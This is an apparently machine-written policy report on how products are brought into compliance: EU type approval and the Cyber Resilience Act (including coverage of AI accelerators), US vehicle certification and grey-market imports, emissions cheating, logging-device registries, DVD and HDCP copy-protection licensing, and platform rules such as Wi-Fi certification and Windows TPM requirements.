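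The regulation also added checks by authorities the manufacturer did not choose. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five tests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also runs its own tests and cannot use the technical service that tested the model for its original approval.

When the Commission orders corrective measures, it can fine a company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, unless a member state has already penalized the same offence. The maximum fine for 100,000 cars would be €3 billion, which could exceed almost any saving from leaving out a component.

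The Commission also inspects the approval authorities, normally once every five years. It examines a random sample of their approvals, but each visit can last at most three days. An authority can refuse to recognize an approval it believes another granted wrongly, and the Commission settles the dispute if the authority that granted it objects. Makers still choose and pay the authority, and may learn informally which one is likely to be easiest before they apply.

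### CE marking: approval by the maker

The EU could not run such a system for every toaster and laptop. For most products that need a CE mark, the maker works out which EU laws apply, tests the product or has it tested, and compiles a technical file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the mark. National authorities can ask for the file and remove the product from sale, but usually only after it has reached the market. The EU's common-charger rule for phones also works this way.

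For riskier products, the law may require an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated. Much of the dispute over any CE-marking law is therefore about which products can avoid this assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies this approach to cybersecurity. It covers "products with digital elements", which the European Union's (2025) technical descriptions of the Act's product categories define as software or hardware products and any remote data processing they rely on, including components placed on the market separately. The Act applies only if a product's intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Its exclusions include cars covered by the type-approval rules, medical devices, and products made exclusively for national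 security or defence.

*The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, lists one set of essential requirements for the product and another for how its maker handles vulnerabilities. The maker must release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings and protect it from unauthorized access. It must also provide security updates for the product's expected life, generally at least five years. Regulation 155 makes a similar division, but under the CRA most products do not need an outside body to confirm compliance beforehand.

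The Act sorts products into classes, and a product's class determines who checks it. The European Union's *Important products with digital elements* (2024), an annex to the Act, begins its first class with software and devices that control access to other systems. The Act's lists also include some processors.

| Class | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Any covered product not on a list | The maker can assess itself |
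| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems; microprocessors and custom chips with security-related functions | The maker can assess itself if it fully applies recognized standards; otherwise a notified body must assess the parts not covered |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (software that runs several virtual computers on one machine), tamper-resistant microprocessors | A notified body, or an EU cybersecurity certificate |
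| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements, smart-meter gateways | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send fuller details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents affecting the product. These duties cover products already on the market.

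The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt from the design requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them later. The exemption applies to individual units, so a manufacturer can't keep supplying new units of an old design without complying. The most serious breaches can bring a fine of €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

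### Whether the Act covers data-centre accelerators

The Act's definitions cover AI accelerators supplied in the EU, although they are not mentioned by name. An accelerator qualifies because it is hardware that exchanges data with other processors or with a network. Components supplied separately also count, so the Act covers accelerators sold as bare chips or circuit boards. It does not exempt equipment sold only to businesses or installed only in data centres. Nvidia and AMD will therefore have to comply for the accelerators they sell in the EU, as will Huawei if it sells any there.

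An accelerator's class is less certain. Class depends on a product's core function, which for an accelerator is arithmetic, even if the chip also encrypts its memory or checks its firmware at start-up. Most accelerators therefore probably belong in the default class, where the vendor assesses its own product. A vendor that promoted a chip chiefly for its security functions would have a weaker case for the default class. Putting a listed security component inside an accelerator does not by itself move the whole product into that component's class.

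The Act mostly does not cover chips that a company keeps for itself, because it applies to "the making available on the market" of products. Google can install its own TPUs in its own European data centre without making them available on the market, and renting out computing time on them does not count as supplying them either. The Act would cover TPUs that Google or Broadcom supplied to a customer in Europe.

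The Act would not require even the covered vendors to add location verification. Its requirements protect a product and its users from attackers, whereas location verification lets an outside party check on the owner. The EU would have to amend the Act or pass another law to require such verification. A single member state would struggle to add the requirement, because the Act forbids member states from blocking compliant products over matters it covers.

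## Self-certification and border checks: US vehicle and engine rules

A new car sold in the United States must comply with two federal laws. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the maker certifies the car's brakes, belts and crash protection itself and needs no approval before selling it. Under the Clean Air Act, the maker must first obtain an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Because the same companies are subject to both laws, comparing the two makes it easier to see what advance approval adds and what it misses.

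### The maker's own certificate

Section 30112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from manufacturing a vehicle for sale, selling it, offering it for sale, introducing it into interstate commerce or importing it unless it meets every applicable safety standard and has a certificate of compliance. The phrase "manufacture for sale" does not cover a vehicle that a company builds and keeps, although driving it on public roads could still count as introducing it into interstate commerce.

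Section 30115 of the U.S. Code, *Certification of compliance*, requires the manufacturer or distributor to certify to the dealer at delivery that the vehicle complies, and the permanent label must show this. A company may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. Dealers who hold a certificate and don't know of any fault have a defence, so liability stays mainly with the company that issued it. The law also counts anyone who imports vehicles for resale as a manufacturer.

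NHTSA checks compliance after cars go on sale, buying new ones on the open market and having them tested against some of the standards. Its coverage used to be patchy. In *NHTSA Oversight and Management of Its Vehicle Safety Compliance* (1987), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NHTSA had left 10 of its 39 testable standards untested for between 5 and 17 years and had never tested three others. A maker that followed the programme could have guessed which standards NHTSA was unlikely to check.

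The threat of a recall probably does more than the tests to keep makers careful. If a model has a safety defect or breaks a standard, the maker must notify the owners and pay for the repair. In a hypothetical case, leaving a $4 part out of 500,000 cars would save $2 million, but recalling those cars at $100 each would cost $50 million. The law also imposes civil penalties, which treat each vehicle as a separate violation, up to a ceiling. Recalls are also common. Those announced between 1990 and 1992 covered about 18.6 million domestic vehicles and more than 7 million imported ones, according to GAO (1994).

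### A non-conforming car at the border

A car built for the German market usually has no American certification label. Without one, it cannot enter the United States as a conforming vehicle, even if it is safe. Its importer has to file a declaration, form HS-7, with customs. The form lists grounds for entry, such as that the car already conforms, that someone will modify it to conform, or that it is only passing through for export.

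The importer of the German saloon would choose to modify it, which is possible only if NHTSA has decided that that model and model year can be made to comply. According to NHTSA's *Certification; Importation of Vehicles and Equipment* (2011), the decision is simpler for cars that closely resemble a version certified for the American market. For other cars, somebody has to supply crash-test data or comparable evidence.

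The importer must also be a registered importer or have a contract with one. Registered importers are businesses that have shown NHTSA they have the skill and money to do the conversion. Federal regulations also require the importer to post a bond worth 150 per cent of the car's dutiable value, on top of the ordinary customs bond (eCFR, *Importation of Vehicles and Equipment*, 2026).

The registered importer then has 120 days to finish the work and certify it. According to the eCFR's *Duties of a registered importer* (2026), the importer must modify the car at a facility that NHTSA knows about, carry out any outstanding recall repairs and attach its own label. It must describe each modification to NHTSA for the first car of a given model and year, and send unaltered photographs as evidence for every car. The person who signs the certification must have witnessed the modifications or reviewed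 an employee's full record of them. The importer must also destroy or export the foreign parts it removed, a rule that NHTSA tightened after finding such parts for sale online.

Even then, the firm may not sell the car or register it for road use until NHTSA releases the bond or 30 days have passed. NHTSA can demand an inspection during that time, which extends the wait. The firm must keep its records for ten years and is responsible for later safety recalls unless the original manufacturer takes them on.

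If the car fails, the importer must hand it over for export at no cost to the government or abandon it to the United States. The regulations accept proof of destruction instead only in special cases, such as cars admitted for research or to support a request for a new model's eligibility. An importer who does none of these owes the full bond. For the $20,000 saloon, the importer would have spent $50,000 in total on a car that is still illegal. Because the bond is so large, NHTSA doesn't have to find and sue a private owner once the car is on the road.

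### The grey market of the 1980s

The rules were much looser before 1990. Under a regulation dating from 1968, any importer could bring in a non-conforming car and had 120 days to show that it had been made to meet the standards. In the early 1980s a strong dollar made these "grey market" cars a bargain. In 1985 one dollar bought more than three German marks. GAO's *Auto Safety and Emissions* (1986) cited an EPA estimate that the buyer of one popular model could save $9,000 even after paying for the modifications. Imports rose from about 2,400 in 1980 to a peak of 66,900 in 1985, which was still less than 1 per cent of the market.

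Importers had to post a bond even then, but NHTSA judged the modifications from paperwork, without inspecting the workshops or testing the cars. GAO reviewed the documents for five NHTSA-approved cars with the original manufacturers, and none of the five met all the standards. When NHTSA had two imported cars inspected and crash-tested, one failed eight standards and the other nine. Mercedes-Benz dealers reported faults in about 95 per cent of the grey-market cars they serviced, although Mercedes had a commercial interest in that result.

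GAO recommended that NHTSA approve and reinspect the workshops. NHTSA disagreed and never adopted the recommendation, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Auto Safety and Emissions*. Congress then enacted much the same idea in the Imported Vehicle Safety Compliance Act of 1988. From 31 January 1990, the Act restricted permanent imports to models that could be modified and required registered importers to make the modifications.

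By 1992 NHTSA was recording fewer than 300 permanent grey-market imports a year. The Act doesn't explain the whole decline, because imports had already fallen to 23,900 in 1986, two years before Congress passed it. NHTSA and industry officials told GAO that the main cause was the exchange rate. Officials also thought the programme deterred some importers, and GAO found that the bond gave NHTSA real power to make people export cars they weren't converting.

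The trade later returned on a larger scale. NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2007) records 212,210 non-conforming vehicles entering for modification in 2002, over 97 per cent of them from Canada. Canadian safety standards resemble American ones, so these vehicles generally need fewer changes. The Act therefore did not end the trade when prices made it profitable, but it did direct the trade through firms that NHTSA can inspect and deregister.

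Temporary imports were the bigger loophole. Visitors could bring in non-conforming cars without converting them, and customs officers often had no record of who left again. North Carolina alone identified 1,487 grey-market vehicles in the first half of 1992, about five times as many as NHTSA recorded for the whole country that year. NHTSA could fine overstayers up to $1,000 but had never tried, because it doubted that the Justice Department would pursue individual cases. GAO suggested working more closely with the states, which control registration. Registration is also the point at which European type approval catches cars that customs missed.

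The 1988 Act also created the exemption for vehicles at least 25 years old, so a car built in December 2001 qualifies in December 2026. The exemption benefits collectors but is of little use to manufacturers, which would have to wait 25 years to sell each vehicle under it.

### Engines that need a certificate first

For emissions, the maker applies to the EPA for a certificate before it sells any engines. The application contains test results and a description of the emission controls, and the EPA can repeat the tests in its own laboratory. Each certificate covers a family of similar engines for one model year. Selling or importing a new engine without a certificate is an offence in itself, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the engine exceeds emission limits.

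Much depends on who runs the test. In the 1980s the EPA approved most grey-market cars based on results from private laboratories it recognized. In 1984 the EPA and California retested 27 cars that had passed at these laboratories, and only one passed every part. The EPA later started reinspecting the 46 laboratories. By mid-1986 it had visited 12 and was trying to withdraw recognition from three. From July 1989 it also licensed importers, approving nine after auditing each one.

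The Volkswagen case showed that even an honestly run laboratory test can give the wrong result. Volkswagen obtained certificates for roughly 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 sold in the United States. The cars' software could recognize the official test because it followed a published driving pattern on rollers. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

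Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. After the fraud became public, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests under conditions it did not disclose in advance. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, in addition to the cost of buying back or repairing cars. The certificate had not stopped the cars from reaching customers. Testing after sale exposed the fraud, and the government could punish it because it had power over a large company with American assets. A self-certification system also relies on testing after sale and on that power.

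Glider kits were a less secretive way around the engine rules. A glider kit is a new truck body and chassis without an engine. An assembler fits it with a used or rebuilt engine, often one designed before modern emission limits. The kits were originally meant to salvage good engines from wrecked trucks, but once strict limits took full effect in 2010, a new-looking truck with an old engine became an attractive way to avoid the cost and maintenance of modern emission controls.

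The EPA estimated that annual sales of gliders rose from fewer than 1,000 before 2010 to about 10,000 in 2015. EPA engineers tested two of them in 2017 and measured about 43 times as much nitrogen oxide at highway speeds as from conventional new trucks. The engines could meet the older limits that applied to them without any cheating software. The rule's weakness was that it set limits by the age of the engine, even when the rest of the truck was new.

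The EPA largely closed this gap with a 2016 rule that, from 2018, limited each small assembler to 300 gliders a year with old engines. In July 2018 the agency announced that it would temporarily not enforce the cap. An appeals court suspended that decision, and the EPA withdrew it within three weeks of the announcement. Any mandate that applies only to new components encourages assemblers to use old ones, particularly when the old ones are cheaper to run.

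### A register that makers could join by themselves

An electronic logging device records a truck driver's working hours so that inspectors can check them against the legal limits. Truck operators covered by the rule must use a device on a register kept by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), so a listing is effectively permission to sell. But Land Line's *Revoked ELD placed back on FMCSA’s approved list* (2026) reports that since 2017 makers had been able to get onto the register by certifying their own devices.

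The register therefore filled with devices that nobody had tested independently. The FMCSA removed 38 of them in 2025. It had removed another 27 by early March 2026, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026), and further batches followed in May and July. The largest batch came in November, when the agency removed 121 devices at once, more than in all of 2025, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Some removals are brief, because the agency lets a maker back onto the register once it has corrected the faults. It reinstated three devices in the first two months of 2026.

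The threat of removal from the registry did little to deter makers with no reputation to protect. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that under the old system a maker could easily register a non-compliant device or re-register a revoked one. Two of the 12 devices removed in May 2026 shared an address and ownership with a third, Phoenix ELD, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). Court documents linked Phoenix to an alleged cheating scheme at a 200-truck fleet, where drivers swore that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours.

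That allegation also points to a problem with the product. Few car buyers want weak brakes, but some truck operators would pay more for a logging device that lets them break the rules. Honest makers can then lose customers because their devices work. Buyers won't report the dishonest makers, since they are getting what they wanted.

Removal also burdens honest customers. The FMCSA gives them up to 60 days to replace a revoked device, and drivers must use paper logs or logging software in the meantime. A carmaker must pay for its own recall, but a trucking company with a revoked device has to find a new supplier and may have to try to get its money back from the old one.

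In December 2025 the FMCSA announced that it would vet applications before listing a device. It would first review the maker's contact details and the device's technical specifications and images, then compare the device with others already registered, revoked or awaiting a decision (CDLLife, 2025). This should catch crude attempts to re-register a device under a new name. But the vetting is still mainly a check of documents, and NHTSA's experience in the 1980s suggests that documents alone are poor evidence of how a product performs.

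### When a maker's own word is enough

Self-certification works best when the authority can identify the maker and the maker has assets to lose. An established carmaker has factories, dealers and a brand, so it can't escape a penalty by reopening under another name, the way some makers of logging devices apparently could. The bond for imported cars substitutes for such assets because it puts money at risk before the car enters the country. An authority could demand something similar from an unknown manufacturer of any product.

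Testing after sale also has to be cheap enough for the authority to do it regularly. An inspector can see whether a car has a high-mounted rear brake light, but testing the fuel system or side-door strength properly means destroying the car. NHTSA staff generally relied on engineering judgement to decide whether converted imports met such standards. That may be reasonable for a few hundred cars a year, but it gives weaker assurance than a crash test. Where a test is very expensive, or where a product can detect it as Volkswagen's cars did, the authority needs more than occasional sampling to back up a manufacturer's declaration.

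Finally, the authority needs the power to make someone repair or withdraw products already in customers' hands. The 1988 Act gave registered importers this duty for the cars they converted, but GAO found that none of the 148 recalls of imported vehicles between 1990 and 1992 had included a grey-market car. Only about 20 per cent of the permanent imports in NHTSA's records had gone through a registered importer, mainly because a temporary exemption let owners of older purchases use other workshops. For the rest, NHTSA had no registered firm to call on when a fault appeared.

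## Licensing a technology that every product needs: disc and display copy protection

When DVDs went on sale in the 1990s, no US law required the players to resist copying, but a private licence did. The film studios encrypted their discs, scrambling the data so that only a device with the right secret numbers, called keys, could play them. A licensing body supplied keys only to manufacturers that agreed to its design requirements. A manufacturer that refused could still sell a disc player, but it would not have played most of the films in the shops.

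Any company that builds a product using DVD encryption needs a licence, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc* (2009). This requirement doesn't depend on a sale, so a firm that builds players only for its own offices needs the keys just as an exporter does.

### Why the industries chose a licence

The studios first tried to get a law. In the spring of 1996, their trade association and that of the electronics makers showed the computer industry a draft bill that would have required every device that could record films digitally to look for copy-control information in the film and obey it. Marks and Turnbull (1999), in *Technical Protection Measures*, wrote that the computer companies unanimously rejected the bill because they thought government should stay out of computer design and the scheme would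 cripple their products while giving little security. Marks was a lawyer at Time Warner, and Turnbull represented Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company that first licensed the DVD encryption, so their account comes from two interested parties.

The bill relied on flags, which are short codes that indicate whether a film may be copied. A flag has no effect on a machine that doesn't check for it, so someone has to require every manufacturer to build in that check. If the film is encrypted instead, a machine without the keys receives only scrambled data. Its manufacturer has to request the keys, and whoever controls them can attach conditions.

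The computer companies therefore insisted on encryption. The electronics makers worried about the cost until two of them, Matsushita and Toshiba, proposed a scheme designed for DVD. Computer engineers then had to rework it because decrypting a film would have taken almost all the processing power of a standard PC at the time. The three industries agreed on the result, the Content Scramble System (CSS), later that year.

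Each industry had a reason to compromise. The studios would not release films on DVD without protection, the electronics makers wanted a successor to the videocassette recorder (VCR), and the computer companies wanted people to watch films on PCs. A licence of this kind is also much easier to introduce with a new format than to add to an old one. Nobody owned a DVD player yet, whereas record companies could not start encrypting music CDs because the discs would not have worked in the players people already had.

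Once the major studios were using CSS, a company that wanted to sell ordinary DVD players had little choice but to license it, although participation was formally voluntary. Studios could release unencrypted discs, and a rival protection system called DIVX reached the market.

### What makers had to accept

Copy-protection licences usually contain two sets of terms. Compliance rules govern what a product must and must not do with the film, and robustness rules set how well the product must resist tampering. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules* for PlayReady, its system for protecting video, has the same two parts.

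The CSS licence regulated almost every way that a film could leave the player. In a computer, the decrypted film could not pass in compressed form through internal connections that the user could reach. Analogue outputs to a television had to carry Macrovision, a signal that disrupts recording by VCRs. The original licence banned digital outputs because the industries had not yet agreed on a way to protect them. It allowed unprotected connections to ordinary computer monitors because so many people already used them.

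Players also had to block playback of CSS films from recordable discs and enforce region codes, which stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. Princeton CITP's *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications* described 48 dense pages, mostly of prohibitions, with a surprising amount of text on region codes. These codes do nothing to prevent copying, but the studios could get them into players because they were already negotiating over the keys. The FCC similarly uses equipment authorization to enforce hearing-aid rules.

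Robustness was harder to secure than compliance. Some early players had region controls that were easy to defeat, and Marks and Turnbull reported widespread flouting of the codes in 1998 and early 1999. The definition of robustness was also controversial. Like the FCC's "readily" test for radio scanners, it requires a judgement about how much effort a user might make.

The DVD CCA took over CSS licensing from Matsushita in 1999. Its rules provide for a board with five directors from the studios, three from electronics makers, three from computer companies and one at large. Makers as a group therefore have some influence over the terms, but an individual applicant cannot negotiate them. An applicant receives the detailed technical specifications only after signing and must follow later amendments.

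More than 300 companies had licensed CSS by 2009. The DVD CCA charges administration fees but no royalty. It says every licensee must name an agent in California, wherever the company is based. Foreign carmakers must similarly name a US resident to receive legal papers.

The licence also let the studios enforce it, although they were not the licensor. They could ask a court to order a maker to stop selling a non-compliant product, but they could not claim damages. A maker therefore risked being sued by several wealthy film companies as well as by a small licensing body. The agreement stated that a breach would cause "irreparable" injury, which is one of the things a US court considers before it orders a company to stop selling a product.

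### From the drive to the screen

The licence had to bind several kinds of manufacturer because a film passes through several products during playback. When somebody inserts a protected DVD, the drive withholds the contents until it and the playback hardware or software have authenticated each other as genuine CSS products. The drive then releases the keys stored on the disc, and the player uses them to unscramble the film. A maker of playback software therefore needs a licence even if it buys its drives from a licensed company.

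DVD CCA has separate licence categories for makers of players, drives, descramblers, decryption modules and the authentication parts inside them. A player that can also work as a drive must meet the rules for both, according to a clause in Law Insider's *DVD Players Clause Samples*. Assemblers and resellers receive no technical specifications, so the secrets stay with the companies that need them.

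CSS did not protect the picture after it left the player. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) does this by encrypting the picture on the cable to the screen. Digital Content Protection, a subsidiary of the chipmaker Intel, licenses HDCP. Digital Content Protection (2000) published the first specification, which required changes to both the computer's graphics system and the display. Each HDCP device has its own set of secret keys, and the source sends protected video only to a display that demonstrates it has valid keys.

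A company that makes only monitors doesn't need a DVD licence, but without HDCP keys, its monitors can't show protected high-definition video from a compliant player. This is because the disc licences restrict what a player may connect to. For example, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray discs, and its licensing body's compliance rules list HDCP among the authorized digital outputs (AACS LA, 2021). The studios could therefore put pressure on display makers through the player makers, without a separate agreement with each display maker.

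Makers of HDCP products mostly check their own work. Digital Content Protection, the licensor, "strongly recommends" in *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* that they test each model before release, and warns that the test doesn't cover every compliance requirement. A maker whose product doesn't comply can face legal action from the licensor or the studios. This is closer to American self-certification of cars than to European type approval, except that makers must sign an agreement before they can order keys, so the licensor knows who they are. The *HDCP License Agreement* (2023) also lets the licensor amend the compliance rules later.

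The newer schemes can also withdraw permission from products that people have already bought. AACS LA (2022) specifies that AACS keys are available only under licence, and each licensed device contains a set of them. Every protected disc carries a block of data, which the device combines with its own keys to derive the film's key. If one device's keys leak, the licensing body can issue a new block that those keys cannot use, and disc makers put it on later releases. The device can still play old discs but not the new ones. Under HDCP, a film can similarly carry a list of revoked devices, and the player checks the display against that list before sending the picture.

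This gives a licensor more power than a carmaker has in a recall, because the owner does not have to bring the product in. But owners may find that their players can't play new films because of a leak they had nothing to do with.

A licence can also phase out an old feature by a set date, as European vehicle law does. The DVD industries had to allow analogue outputs because people's televisions needed them. CDRinfo's *AACS Content Protection Scheme Details* described AACS's planned "analog sunset", which would limit analogue outputs to standard definition by 2010 and end them by 2013. The Blu-ray Disc Association's format licence also required new models of PC drive, together with their playback software, to detect when a disc lacked an identifier called the BD-ROM Mark. One of its deadlines fell 90 days after the licensor announced that test discs were available, which gave makers time to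 check their designs.

### Suing a maker that breaks the terms

Refusing keys works only against a company that doesn't yet have them. Kaleidescape, which had a CSS licence, sold a home entertainment system that copied DVDs and played the films without the discs. The DVD CCA sued it for breach of contract in December 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State appeals court rules against Kaleidescape in DVD case* (2009).

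The DVD CCA lost at first because it had kept the relevant specifications secret until Kaleidescape signed the contract. In 2007 the trial court held that the specifications were therefore not part of the contract. A California appeals court reversed that decision in August 2009. It held that the specifications did bind Kaleidescape and told the trial court to decide whether the company had violated them, as Loeb & Loeb's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc* (2009) explains. The two sides settled in June 2014, according to DVD CCA's *Judge Approves Agreement Ending Litigation with Kaleidescape* (2014).

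The dispute had lasted nine and a half years. Unlike Hikvision, which lost sales while it waited for the FCC, Kaleidescape already had what it needed to sell its products, so it could keep selling them when the court refused an injunction in 2007.

RealNetworks, a software company, treated Kaleidescape's product as a "blueprint". It took a CSS licence in August 2007 and on 30 September 2008 released RealDVD, a $29.99 program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. A court temporarily stopped sales on 3 October. This case moved faster partly because the studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) as well as the contract.

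The DMCA added section 1201 to US copyright law. The section, published in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans making, importing or selling products for circumventing copy protection. The ban covers a product if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or somebody markets it for that purpose.

RealNetworks replied that it was not a hacker, that it had a licence, and that its copies had stronger encryption than the original discs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in August 2009. It found that the licence allowed only the temporary copying needed for playback, and that RealDVD skipped the drive lock and authentication when it played a film from the hard drive. A licensee that used its keys for something the licence did not allow could therefore break the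 DMCA as well as the contract. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment, but it kept the product off the market.

The DMCA matters even more for companies that never sign a licence, since a contract can't bind them. Marks and Turnbull argued that without the statute, unlicensed makers could decrypt discs and ignore the rules, leaving honest makers little reason to take a licence. Under a "no mandate" clause that equipment makers wanted, they generally need not design their products to respond to any particular copy-protection measure. But the Act closes off ways around the encryption, so makers who want their products to play popular films have a reason to take a licence.

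Patents are another means of enforcement. A player that follows the DVD standard uses many patented inventions, so the patent owners can sue a maker that has no patent licence. In the United States they can also ask the International Trade Commission to exclude infringing imports, which is useful against a foreign factory with no American assets to seize. Patents normally expire 20 years after the application, however, so this protection weakens as a format ages.

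### The signal that needed a statute

A licence could not bind VCR makers in the same way. Macrovision's signal disrupted a VCR's recording circuits only if those circuits reacted to it. The picture was not encrypted, so a recorder maker needed no keys and had no reason to sign a licence. It could have designed a recorder that ignored the signal, and customers would have welcomed it.

Congress dealt with this in section 1201(k), an exception to the DMCA's general approach. Starting 18 months after the Act passed in October 1998, nobody could make, import or sell a VHS recorder in the United States unless it responded to "automatic gain control copy control technology", the statute's name for the main Macrovision signal. Professional recorders and legally made second-hand ones were exempt. The rule would apply to less common formats only once annual US sales reached a threshold, which was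 1,000 for Beta recorders and 20,000 for 8mm recorders other than camcorders.

In return, Congress barred film companies from using the signal to stop people recording ordinary broadcasts, though they could still put it on prerecorded tapes and pay-per-view films. Such a limit is sensible when a statute forces every maker to support one company's technology, because the makers can no longer refuse if the terms become unreasonable.

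Private licences can contain similar limits if manufacturers bargain for them. Five electronics and computer companies developed a system to protect films sent between devices in the home, and proposed rules that would let people keep copying free television. In 1999 they were still negotiating with the studios over how many copies to allow.

The FCC's broadcast flag had the same weakness as Macrovision's signal, since a receiver could ignore it, but no specific statute like section 1201(k) supported the flag.

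### Whether competitors may license together

Under these arrangements, rival companies agree on technology and terms, which normally raises antitrust concerns. These concerns are greatest for patent pools, in which several owners license their patents as a package. A pool might raise prices or shut out a competing technology. In *Patent Pools*, Lutzker also warns about rules that stop members from licensing outside the pool and broad "grant-back" terms that require licensees to share their own improvements.

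DVD makers needed patent licences as well as CSS keys. Philips, Sony and Pioneer formed one patent pool, and Time Warner and five Japanese manufacturers, including Toshiba and Matsushita, formed another. According to Twice, everyone agreed that a single worldwide licence would be best for the format, but the two groups could not settle the details. Manufacturers therefore had to get licences from both.

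Each group asked the US Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether the department intended to challenge its proposed arrangement. The Philips group applied in July 1998, and Klein (1998), then head of the antitrust division, replied that December. In a press release, the department said it approved the proposal because the pool was designed to capture efficiencies. The Toshiba group also obtained a favourable letter and began licensing in September 1999, after notifying the European Commission (Widescreen Review, *Six Companies License DVD Patents*, 1999).

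The department had already reviewed a patent pool for MPEG-2, the video compression used on DVDs. According to Quimbee's *Patents for MPEG-2 Technology*, the pool contained only patents essential to the standard, and an independent expert checked them. Owners could still license their patents separately, and licensees could develop competing technology. LexPlug's *Patents for MPEG-2 Technology* adds that the pool offered its licence to everyone on non-discriminatory terms and limited the grant-back to essential patents.

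The DVD pools followed the same model. The Department of Justice noted in its letter that Toshiba, for instance, was to offer only patents "essential" to making products that complied with the DVD formats. A maker needs every essential patent, so pooling them saves it from negotiating with each owner. But if a pool included patents on two alternative ways of doing the same job, their owners would no longer compete to license them.

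A favourable letter gives only limited assurance. When the department reviewed a later patent pool for radio tags, it said only that it had "no present intention" of challenging the pool, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues First Patent Pool Business Review Letter*. The DVD letters also concerned patents, so they are weak authority for an agreement among rivals to keep a feature out of everyone's products. The CSS licence is easier to defend because it was open to any company on standard terms, but it also kept products that some people wanted, such as RealDVD, off the market.

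Studios have remained careful about this. MovieLabs, their joint research organization, stated in a later specification for protecting high-quality video that each member company would decide independently whether to require it.

### After the keys became public

Hackers had broken CSS by the end of 1999. Marks and Turnbull blamed one licensee's insecure playback software for exposing a secret that all the other licensees relied on. The hack appeared on a website in Norway, which had not yet banned circumventing copy protection. HDCP failed similarly in September 2010, when somebody published a master key that let anyone generate valid device keys. After that, revoking individual devices achieved little.

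The system's designers wanted to "keep honest people honest" by making copying difficult for ordinary consumers. They did not aim for perfect secrecy or expect to stop professional pirates. A leak therefore damaged the system but did not defeat its purpose. People who looked for copying software could find it, but a well-known manufacturer still could not sell a player with the same function in American shops.

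In the RealNetworks case, almost ten years after CSS was hacked, the court held that the DMCA still protected it, because CSS still prevented the average consumer from copying DVDs and the law does not require a measure to be unbreakable. The studios earned about $12.5 billion from DVD sales in 2007, but that figure does not show how much they would have lost without CSS.

The HDCP licence has also survived. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement & Addendum* (2024) still requires products to meet the compliance and robustness rules. In July 2026, Digital Content Protection was still asking makers to sign an agreement and pay an annual fee before they could order keys for HDCP 1.x, whose master key had been public for almost 16 years.

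## Requirements set by platforms and networks: Windows, Wi-Fi and card payments

Any company can build a Wi-Fi router from the public technical standard, without secret keys like those that makers of DVD players can get only from the licensing body. Yet since March 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, has required every new product it certifies to support strong encryption. Makers accepted this because buyers looked for the Alliance's logo.

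A company or alliance can enforce a platform requirement without a new law. It can withhold a certificate or logo, as the Wi-Fi Alliance does, or stop its software from installing on hardware that doesn't meet the requirement, as Microsoft did with Windows 11. It can also leave access open but offer worse terms, as the payment-card networks did when they made American shops without chip equipment pay for certain frauds.

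### The security module in new PCs

Since July 2016, Microsoft has required new PC models to include a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and can prevent anyone from copying them out. A TPM also helps a PC keep a trustworthy record of the software that ran during start-up. Microsoft argues that this record requires hardware because software alone cannot reliably report whether malware was present at that stage. TPMs had existed for years before the 2016 rule, but mostly in business PCs, according to CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016). Makers of cheap home PCs had little reason to include one because few home users would have asked for it.

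A maker could not avoid the rule indefinitely by updating an old design, because a major change such as a new processor or graphics card also triggered the requirement. Microsoft let makers implement the TPM as a separate chip, a circuit inside another chip, or firmware running in a protected part of the main processor. The firmware version needs no extra chip, which probably made the rule much easier for makers of cheap PCs to accept.

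The rule had little effect on companies that did not need Microsoft's hardware certification. Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* reported that many motherboards (a PC's main circuit board) still came with the TPM switched off, and inferred that the rule had applied only to Microsoft's partners that made complete PCs. Microsoft's support page *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says that most motherboards sold to people who build their own PCs have the TPM turned off by default, although the owner can almost always turn it on.

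### From new models to the operating system

Windows 11, released in October 2021, closed that gap by making TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement of the operating system. The requirement therefore applied to home-built PCs and machines people already owned, as well as to new models. Microsoft also limited which processors could run Windows 11.

Because of the 2016 rule, many PCs sold in the intervening five years already contained a TPM. Tom's Hardware estimated that owners whose processors were no more than three to five years old had a good chance of being able to turn one on. But many older PCs could not meet the requirements.

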